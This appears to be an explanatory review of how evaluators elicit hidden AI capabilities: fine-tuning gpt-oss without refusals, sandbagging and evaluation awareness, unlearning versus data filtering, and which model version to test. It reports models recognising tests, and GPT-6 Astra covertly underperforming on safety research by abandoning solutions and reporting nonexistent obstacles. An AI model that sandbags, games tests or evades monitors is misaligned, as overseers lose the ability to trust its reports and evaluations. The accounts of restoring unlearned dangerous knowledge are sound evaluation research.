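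OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI simulated the attacker using its own best reinforcement learning methods.

The team trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The team then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, and compared both with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below the High threshold in both fields.

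For biology, the model practised using a web browser and trained on specialist questions, including laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. On questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released version scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the expert score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the removal of refusals and to browsing. The model stayed below the expert score on finding errors in protocols, even with extra training for that task.

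The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the others. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models did about equally well. Taking the majority answer from many copies of the model didn't raise its scores.

OpenAI had also filtered the data used to train gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. To estimate the effect, the team removed the refusals from o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without those cuts. The two models did about equally well in biology, so halving some of the data apparently made little difference. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little quickly by training gpt-oss on the missing data, although they also list this as a possible way to get more out of the model. The comparison involved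 two different models, and it didn't test what happens when a developer leaves out dangerous knowledge altogether.

For cybersecurity, the model trained on 264 CTF challenges with a command line and a browser, and the team blocked websites that contained solutions. It scored slightly higher on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model remained below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

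Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that had mattered most in biology, made little difference in cybersecurity. The model had never refused a cyber task, so it had no refusals to remove. It didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning good ideas too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for this kind of work.

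The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and a scaffold in which the model chose the best of several possible next steps. No method added more than four percentage points. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to have a 75% chance of solving it, which is probably too many for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

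Unlike the password experiments, this study had no known maximum level of ability to compare against, so the flat cyber result could mean that the model was already near its limit or that the training was inadequate. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why a determined attacker might do better. The training dataset was fairly small, left out some skills, and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were basic, and other researchers had improved results with agents that keep track of their progress and delegate work. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor way to bring out knowledge, as opposed to reasoning.

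A score below o3's is less reassuring if OpenAI underestimated what o3 could do. But OpenAI probably also underestimated the other open-weight models, because it didn't fine-tune them, and this made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

### What must be true for fine-tuning to work

Redwood Research sets out three conditions under which fine-tuning on a dangerous task should remove underperformance. Evaluators train the model on some tasks and test it on others. A model that underperforms on the test tasks must be likely to underperform on the training tasks too, the training must penalise that underperformance, and the penalty must eliminate it.

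Training can't correct behaviour that doesn't occur during training. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, pick five at random for training and keep the rest for testing. If a model hides its ability on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task is in the test set, and training may not correct the hiding. Ordinary helpful-only training should remove most of a general reluctance to do harm, because that reluctance will probably show up on many tasks, but sandbagging could be much more selective.

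The password experiments are encouraging because training on one subject often restored performance on another. But those models underperformed across whole subjects, and none was designed to hide a single strategically important ability. Evaluators also have a reason to keep the training tasks distinct from the test tasks, since a model trained on close matches may learn a new skill, and its higher score would no longer show what it could do before. That matters less for an open-weight model, because an attacker could teach it the same skill.

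The training signal also has to favour the model's best work. Human demonstrations won't bring out abilities beyond the demonstrators' own, and human graders can't reward good work they don't recognise. Redwood Research thinks people can stay ahead for a while by putting in more effort, for example by spending a week checking something an AI agent produced in five minutes. Even so, the best strategy for a model may not be a human one. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model trained to imitate those experts might well do worse.

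Both experiments support this concern. Weak demonstrations held back the password-locked models, and gpt-oss gained nothing from a stronger model's solutions, even after rewriting them in its own words. The condition is easier to meet in cybersecurity, where a computer can check whether the flag is correct, than in biology, where a grader can accept a written answer that fails in the laboratory.

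Finally, training has to remove the behaviour it penalises. "Don't sandbag" is a simple rule, so a model should be able to learn it from a few examples, much as it learns to stop refusing. The near-zero refusal rate in gpt-oss and the single demonstrations that unlocked coding ability both fit this. Training is less likely to remove rare sandbagging. If a model underperforms on one task in a thousand, fixing this changes its average training score by at most 0.1 percentage points, yet that task could be the one that matters. Some abilities may also be impractical to train on directly. For example, a future model might learn to work on month-long projects without direct training in them, and evaluators might have no practical way to train on tasks that long.

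Another problem is that reinforcement learning depends on the model trying good strategies. A model could avoid these on purpose or be too weak to find them, as with the mathematics problems. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose strategies and check that the model follows them. It also says a model might deliberately interfere with its own training, but considers this speculative and thinks it would require very advanced abilities.

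Redwood Research recommends testing the whole procedure on models with known hidden abilities, as in the password experiments, and hiding those abilities in several different ways. These tests are limited because developers can build only models whose full ability they already know how to observe, and because all of these models underperform by design. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), which studies models built to sandbag, warns that its account of sandbagging could help someone train a model to resist the methods that would expose it.

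### When a model recognises the test

According to Redwood Research, a developer who can show that sandbagging is unlikely may not need to fine-tune for every dangerous task and could prompt a helpful-only model instead. The developer could argue that the model can't come up with sandbagging strategies, that its scores continue the trend of earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models normally do. Redwood Research thought that models at the time were barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires. Evidence from 2026 makes that assessment harder to rely on.

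A model that sandbags only on tests has to recognise them, and models are getting better at this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank article, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's tests, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed that it had noticed in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching a model's written reasoning for signs that it noticed the test will therefore miss most cases. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models rose within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

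A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse on it, and recognition alone doesn't mean the model is sandbagging. Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant with safety expectations when it suspected a test, according to a report on the investment site Upstox, and Anthropic called the effect "moderate". Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study with the opposite result, in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

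The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but their beliefs about what the test measured mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and the study concerned propensity, so its figures don't carry over to tests of ability. But a model could also lose points on a capability test by misjudging what the evaluators want, without intending to hide what it can do.

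GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of unexplained underperformance. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a blog post by thezvi, relays OpenAI's finding that the model sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist when it worked on safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap.

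In most of the original sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misaligned. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said the company had no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious and didn't want to refuse openly. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should worry about this explanation too, since their tasks are bound to look suspicious. Quiet reluctance would lower the score as a refusal does, but it wouldn't be visible in the transcript. Fine-tuning ought to remove this kind of general aversion, although OpenAI's published comparison doesn't test that.

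Strategic sandbagging would be harder to find. The AI publication Transformer quotes Astra's system card (the safety report released with the model), in which OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." OpenAI was particularly worried that its tests of how well it can monitor the model's reasoning could be misleading. It also says in its safety overview for Astra that models of this class could evade such monitoring when instructed to, though it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. These statements show that OpenAI might miss sandbagging, but they aren't evidence that Astra sandbagged on the dangerous-capability tests.

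Researchers can't easily measure sandbagging directly, because they would have to know the ability that the model is hiding. *Propensities Please* (2026) instead proposes giving a model harmless data-analysis questions while telling it that the test is a proxy for a dangerous ability, and that the developer will remove that ability if the model answers too many questions correctly. If the model then gave worse answers, this would show that it is willing to sandbag, but not whether it had done so on any particular real test.

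Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that Claude Opus 4.6 isn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about it, citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, among other things. It puts the risk of sabotage by the model at "very low but not negligible". The argument depends partly on what the model can't do, and a model that sandbagged well enough would appear to have the same limitations. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness may have weakened the tests of the model's alignment, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness more closely.

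Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a later risk report on an unreleased model. By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in ability. A developer can't use such tests to look for a suspicious dip in a model's progress.

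## If dangerous knowledge was left out of training, can tools put it back?

A few examples can bring out an ability only if the model already has it. Developers can therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents before training. A cheaper option is to train the model on everything and then train it again to remove the dangerous knowledge, which researchers call **unlearning**. Both methods can produce the same low score on a test of dangerous biology, but we would expect different things to raise that score.

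If unlearning only suppresses the knowledge, the facts are still in the weights, and a little further training should bring them back, perhaps even training on an unrelated subject. If the model never learned the facts because they were filtered out of its training data, unrelated training shouldn't help, and someone would have to train it on documents that contain them. But a model can also use facts it reads in its prompt, so a search tool or a folder of papers could supply the missing facts without further training.

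### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested it on WMDP-Bio. This is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%.

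The team gave each method an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A perfect method would reduce the model to guessing on WMDP-Bio, leave its other abilities intact, and score 1. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal activity, scored highest of the eight methods. It cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 70% to 26% and lowered general ability by about one point, for a score of (44 − 1)/(70 − 25), or 0.96.

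Che and colleagues then tried to get the knowledge back. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or internal activity. The best prompt attack raised the circuit-broken model's score from 26% to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, almost its original score. Models treated with seven of the eight methods ended up scoring between 57% and 71%. The eighth method kept the score to 36%, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently. Fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, each a small update to the weights.

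An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking had worked. These models behaved much like the password-locked ones, which often recovered their abilities after a single demonstration. Tampering tests are also useful for models whose weights stay private. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning generally recovered more ability than the best of the five prompt attacks, so evaluators can use its results as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. Fine-tuning also took less computation than the leading prompt attacks.

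### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowledge is harder to restore when the model never learned it. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in their training data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more science and more examples of following instructions.

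The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for 6,178 terms that a language model had picked out of papers on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the web text, went straight into the training data. A small language model trained on labelled examples then reviewed the rest and rejected any that seemed to contain the target knowledge. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

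O'Brien and colleagues mostly studied two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, without review. This removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter was the same in the first phase but included the review in the second, where it removed 4.96%.

WMDP-Bio is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. It also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare the options. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page on which the group published the models, gives these scores:

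| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Weak filter, with circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 41.5% |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, so the filter probably left some knowledge or some skill at taking tests. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores equally, by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

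To save money, the team trained even the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so the filter had much less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading commercial model.

### Teaching the filtered models what they missed

To test how well the filtering would hold, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) on 24,453 scientific papers from the WMDP project, including those the test questions were based on. The filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model, according to EleutherAI's blog post on the study, *Deep Ignorance*. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning.

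Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, an even clearer contrast. One would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents the model from learning it.

Filtering still isn't a permanent barrier. The fine-tuning used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, since the WMDP project spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly hazardous material should be harder to assemble. But nobody has measured how much effort it takes to collect enough of that material to make a difference.

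The team also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false versions of the papers. This didn't clearly help and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false papers still made the models more familiar with the subject.

### Handing the model the missing text

An attacker with a search tool could skip the fine-tuning. To test this, the team took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The models got only the question in the closed-book test, and the abstract as well in the open-book test.

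The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book test and nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the entire gain came from the supplied text.

Circuit breaking worked better here because it disrupts the model whenever it processes the subject, including when the subject appears in the prompt. Circuit-broken models often failed to answer correctly even when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore protect against different attacks, and a developer can use both. But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested, including the two combined, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

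O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model, so the model may add little danger. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and explain how they fit together to someone who wouldn't have known what to search for.

The open-book test can't settle this, because it mostly measures reading comprehension. The model receives exactly the right passage, which EleutherAI compares to "perfect retrieval", and has to pick out one fact. A real search can return irrelevant or contradictory pages, and some of the information may be unpublished or, like practical laboratory skill, may not be written down anywhere. The models also weren't trained as assistants or agents, so the experiment didn't show whether they could have found the passages themselves.

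Search can also change which requests a model refuses. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) cites earlier research in which safety-trained models with access to retrieved text often behaved less safely than uncensored models without it. If a model's score rises when evaluators turn on browsing, the model may have found a missing fact or stopped refusing. Evaluators can separate these effects by testing a helpful-only model with and without browsing.

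### Testing the model with a library

A closed-book test measures the knowledge in a model's weights, but the danger also depends on the documents its user can give it. A filtered model can be much more dangerous with those documents than its closed-book score suggests, so a low score is weak evidence of safety if the threat model includes someone with internet access. The score is still useful for checking whether the filter worked and for judging the risk from someone who can't get the documents.

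Evaluators can learn more by adding a test in which the model does its own searching. If it does well when given the right passage but badly when it has to search, the main obstacle is finding the information. A better search tool, or a user who already has the papers, could remove that obstacle. If the model does badly even with the passage, either it can't use the information or something is suppressing the answer. Fine-tuning can help evaluators tell which.

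Developers could also restore filtered knowledge deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model, keep its weights private, and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. Researchers would keep a useful tool, and other users would get only the filtered model. But the company could no longer rely on an inability argument for the whole system. It would need a control argument that untrusted users can't reach the database or supply the same documents themselves.

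### Would filtering work on larger models?

Later experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, though they used even smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a harmless document can contain a few revealing sentences. At the largest size, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning attacks than a leading unlearning method.

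Filtering also tended to have a stronger effect on larger protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models with up to 3 billion weights that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins without harming their performance on others.

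Developers may be able to make relearning even harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text while repeatedly pushing them to get worse at medical text. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as an ordinary filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one.

The largest language models in these filtering experiments had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that the filter leaves in. The closest evidence at a larger scale is OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss, where halving some of the biology data made little apparent difference, but that removal was much milder.

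Filtering at that scale is also difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it effective against some unwanted abilities but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Cyberattacks, by contrast, rely heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a developer could hardly filter out without ruining the model for legitimate work.

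Even if a model is more resistant to fine-tuning, a user can still put the papers in the prompt. If larger models are better at finding and combining sources, a closed-book test could underestimate their capabilities even more.

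## Which version of the model should be tested?

A model trained on filtered data may fail a closed-book biology test but do well when evaluators give it the right paper. Both scores are accurate, so the developer has to decide which to compare with the capability threshold. Some people want evaluators to test the strongest version anyone could plausibly build. Others would test the version that attackers in the threat model could build, and still others would test the model as shipped, with the tools and limits that users receive. These approaches differ mainly in how far the tested version may depart from the model's current setup.

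### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed a useful set of terms for this in 2023. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, begin with **affordances**, the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access. They then define three sets of capabilities:

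- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do if it had any affordances one cares to imagine.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
- **Reachable capabilities** are what it could do now, plus what it could do with any further affordances it could eventually obtain from where it is.

A chatbot whose weights are in storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it can't do so until someone loads it onto a computer. Sharkey and colleagues also give the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Addition is outside its contextual capabilities but within its reachable ones, because it could find an online calculator. Similarly, a model with internet access but no hacking software can't yet scan a server for an attack, but scanning is within reach if it can rent a machine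 and install the software.

Connecting a system to a browser does not change its absolute capabilities, but it enlarges the other two sets of capabilities. Fine-tuning does change the absolute capabilities. Changing the system's standing instructions or its database of documents does too, because Sharkey and colleagues count these as parts of the system. For example, a model with no skill at hacking might acquire some if its instructions included the manual for a hacking program.

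An as-shipped test measures contextual capabilities. Testing the strongest plausible version is meant to measure absolute capabilities, but it can go beyond them because fine-tuning a model produces a different system. Reachable capabilities lie between the two and are defined by the affordances the system could obtain. Sharkey and colleagues also apply the term when users supply new scaffolding after release. Reachable capabilities therefore depend on who the users are, so an evaluator has to consider particular attackers.

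It can be hard to tell which capabilities a model could reach. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only contact with the world is a terminal for talking to researchers. It might persuade the researchers to give it internet access, so its reachable capabilities could be far larger than its contextual ones. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing every proposed change in affordances, including new tools, new scaffolds and release to more people.

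### The strongest version anyone could plausibly build

METR favors thorough elicitation because people could later end up with a more dangerous model than the one evaluators tested. Its survey of twelve companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), points out that someone may steal the weights and fine-tune them. The developer may let customers fine-tune the model, or may get better at fine-tuning it. Users may also discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the model's refusals.

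Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how much scaffolding can change a model's score. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Scores with recent coding scaffolds usually differ by only a few points, so this jump probably isn't typical, but an evaluator who saw only the original 5% would have had no warning that it was possible.

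Some critics think better scaffolds and prompts are not enough. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies should train versions specifically for dangerous tasks, such as designing a new biological weapon, and test those. According to the essay, only OpenAI has committed to this, and there is limited public evidence that it followed through, though it did train such versions of gpt-oss. A commenter named Daniel, whose team began work on dangerous-capability evaluations in 2022, recalled warning at the time that they would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. His warning is too strong for high scores, but a low score can reassure people who would otherwise have stayed cautious.

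Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, because people keep building better scaffolds. Someone conceded this in reply but added that companies sometimes have specialised versions in house and don't seem to test even those. A more practical demand would be for evaluators to test the strongest version the developer has or could build now, and leave a safety margin for later improvements.

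Restoring all the removed tools and scaffolding could produce false alarms. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, warns that cheap tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. CSIS reports a possible case in biology. Non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, AI access had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage work.

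The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for current ones. Even if it does, it doesn't show that evaluators had restored too much. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, and removing the model's tools would not have made the written task more like laboratory work. A more realistic test would be a better remedy for this kind of false alarm.

False alarms delay useful products and burden them with safeguards they may not need. If every restored model crosses the threshold, the threshold no longer helps anyone decide which models to worry about. Still, a developer can withdraw a false alarm after further testing, but may not be able to withdraw a dangerous model it has released.

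The extra ability may also come from the evaluator. Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a magazine interview about early tests of that model, describes evaluators who had the model produce several options and then chose the most promising one themselves. Sometimes they corrected mistakes by hand, such as facts the model had made up. They did this to estimate an upper bound on what the model might plausibly do. But if a virologist picks the one workable plan out of ten, the success is partly due to the virologist's skill.

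Evaluators can check how much of the result comes from the expert by having the same expert attempt the task without the model. They can also record each correction the expert makes and report the score with and without it. Whether such help belongs in the test depends on the attacker, because a state weapons programme has virologists who can choose among plans, while a novice works alone.

### A version matched to the attacker

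AISI uses elicitation experiments to study what different attackers could get out of a model. It considers how skilled they are at elicitation, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing power they have. An attacker needs to know the subject both to write good prompts and to judge the answers. OpenAI and Microsoft also tie elicitation to the attackers in their threat models.

A red team is a group that plays the attacker. According to Redwood Research, its test puts an upper limit on the danger if the team is at least as good at getting harmful work out of the model as the people the developer is worried about. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. There are probably fewer than 100 such terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled than any of them. If the contractors can't get the model to do serious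 harm, it is reasonable to think that the terrorists can't either.

The comparison should also include time, because a larger red team doesn't always put in more work than a smaller group of attackers. One hundred contractors who work for four weeks put in 400 person-weeks, while ten attackers who work for a year put in 520. The attackers would probably still do worse, since they have less skill and, if they work alone, will repeat one another's mistakes.

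Evaluators can make up for a shortage of time with better access, such as a helpful-only model or the ability to fine-tune, which an attacker using the public product lacks. Barnett and Thiergart accept this as a reason for confidence only if nobody can steal the weights, because a thief would have the same access. They also doubt that evaluators can match a state, which has far greater resources and keeps much of its expertise secret. NIST adds that an organisation may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge, and that a fully realistic imitation could itself be dangerous or unethical.

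If an AI system is no better than human experts, a government that already employs such experts may find it easier to use them than the system. Barnett and Thiergart make this point but allow an important exception for systems that can automate attacks on a scale nobody could manage before. Such a system might be worth a large investment in elicitation even if it worked below human level. Recent models have completed AISI's simulated attacks on their own, which makes this exception harder to dismiss.

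Redwood Research concedes that a developer's red team probably can't substitute for the whole machine-learning research community, which may greatly improve scaffolds and fine-tuning after the test. It proposes dividing time into periods in which conditions stay roughly fixed. The red team tests the model against a cautious estimate of current conditions and repeats the test as methods improve. It can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so it should be able to keep up with one.

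This answer depends on the developer being able to act on a bad result. If the model runs only on the developer's own secure servers, the developer can add safeguards or switch it off. Repeating the test is much less useful if the developer has already released the weights.

Matching the test to an attacker also fails when the threat is the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, might use abilities that no human evaluator had discovered. Redwood Research therefore treats this threat as a separate problem, for which developers test a version of the model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly might.

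### The product as shipped, and the risk it adds

NIST's guidelines concern **marginal risk**, the additional risk that a model introduces. NIST reasons that a harmful act usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. The others may require equipment, materials or a way of distributing a weapon. The attacker may already have tools better suited to the job than an AI model, and existing controls, such as restrictions on dangerous materials, may have a greater effect on the real risk. A chatbot that explains only what a textbook explains could therefore do well on a knowledge test but add little risk.

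CSIS asks what additional risk the model creates compared with the tools an actor already has. It calls the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible a "gate." The important questions are how much closer the model brings a given person or group to that gate and whether any obstacles remain.

Several people argue on similar grounds that scrutiny should fit the system. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes judging an AI agent by the actions it can take on its own with the tools and resources it has, so that low-risk systems can get lighter treatment. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, asked NIST to distinguish widely open models from more controlled ones and suggested a marginal-risk framework as one way to do it. A company that sells a chatbot with no access to other software can reasonably object to being judged as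 if it sold an autonomous hacking agent.

But marginal risk determines what evaluators compare the result with, not which version of the model they test. They can compare either the shipped product or a fully restored model with the best alternative. The scope of NIST's guidelines includes models that people "could easily" modify to become dangerous, so the guidelines don't support looking only at the shipped product.

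The comparison is also misleading if evaluators elicit one model's capabilities more thoroughly than the other's. Suppose an attacker with a good scaffold succeeds at a task 45% of the time with an existing open-weight model and 50% of the time with a new one. If evaluators use the scaffold only with the existing model, the new one might score only 30%, and they would wrongly conclude that it is less useful to the attacker.

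Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large increase in risk. If six models in a row each add five percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, the total increase is 30 points, though no single release looks alarming. OpenAI avoids this problem in its threshold for biological weapons by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

The most serious objection to testing only the product is that it leaves out theft and later upgrades. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares current practice to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before it has any customers, because someone may steal it, or misuse it inside the company.

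Testing a model as shipped can account for upgrades if the verdict applies only to the tested configuration and the developer tests again before adding a tool or raising a limit. Sharkey and colleagues recommend audits of changes in affordances, which would enforce this. But these audits wouldn't stop someone who stole the model from adding a browser.

### Hosted, open and internal models

How far evaluators need to restore a model depends on what others can do with it and whether the developer could notice and undo the result. METR points out that a developer can stop public misuse by closing the service, and misuse inside the company by ending internal use. Training is harder to undo, because the weights remain and someone could still steal them.

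| Case | Who could restore what | Cost | Could the developer notice? | Could it reverse the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat model without tools | Users can paste in documents and the output of commands; the developer can add tools | Users' time; as little as a day's work for the developer | Often, from records of conversations | Yes, by blocking users or removing the tools |
| Hosted model with users' own tools | Users can add scaffolds, browsers, command lines and larger token budgets | Often tens of dollars for a long run, plus the work of building the tools | In part: it sees what passes through the model but not everything the tools do | It can end access but cannot undo a completed attack |
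| Open weights | Anyone can add all of these and fine-tune the model | From tens of dollars for a modest effort to millions for a determined one | Rarely | No |
| Stronger version inside the company | Staff and internal agents may already have everything; a thief could add the rest | Little for insiders; potentially a great deal for a thief | Yes, with good monitoring | It can end internal use but cannot recover stolen weights |

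A hosted chat model without tools is the strongest case for testing the product as it is. Even then, the user can supply some of what is missing by running a command the model suggests and pasting the result back into the conversation. Sharkey and colleagues count the people looking at a monitor as part of the interface between a system and the world. Relaying commands this way is practical for a short task but would be hopeless for an attack as long as The Last Ones. In biology, where much of the help is advice, pasting in papers could matter more.

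The evaluators should therefore give the model relevant documents and a person who will carry out its suggestions. They should also test it without refusals, in case someone finds a jailbreak. They don't need to add a browser to judge today's product, as long as the developer tests again before switching one on. Testing with a browser now would still take little extra work, and it would help them find out whether that later decision is likely to be difficult.

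When users attach their own tools, the developer supplies only part of the finished system, so a test of the bare model would leave out things that ordinary customers add on their first day. A good test here matches the attacker. The red team can use the best public scaffolds and as much computation as attackers could afford, then repeat the test as scaffolds improve. If customers can fine-tune the model through the developer's service, the red team should fine-tune it too. Sharkey and colleagues suggest using such results to decide whether to offer fine-tuning at all.

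The developer can still look for suspicious activity and close accounts, because every request passes through its servers. But it may see only harmless-looking programming questions if the attacker divides the work among several accounts or uses another company's model for the most harmful parts. Even after an account is closed, the attacker can use the same scaffold with a different model.

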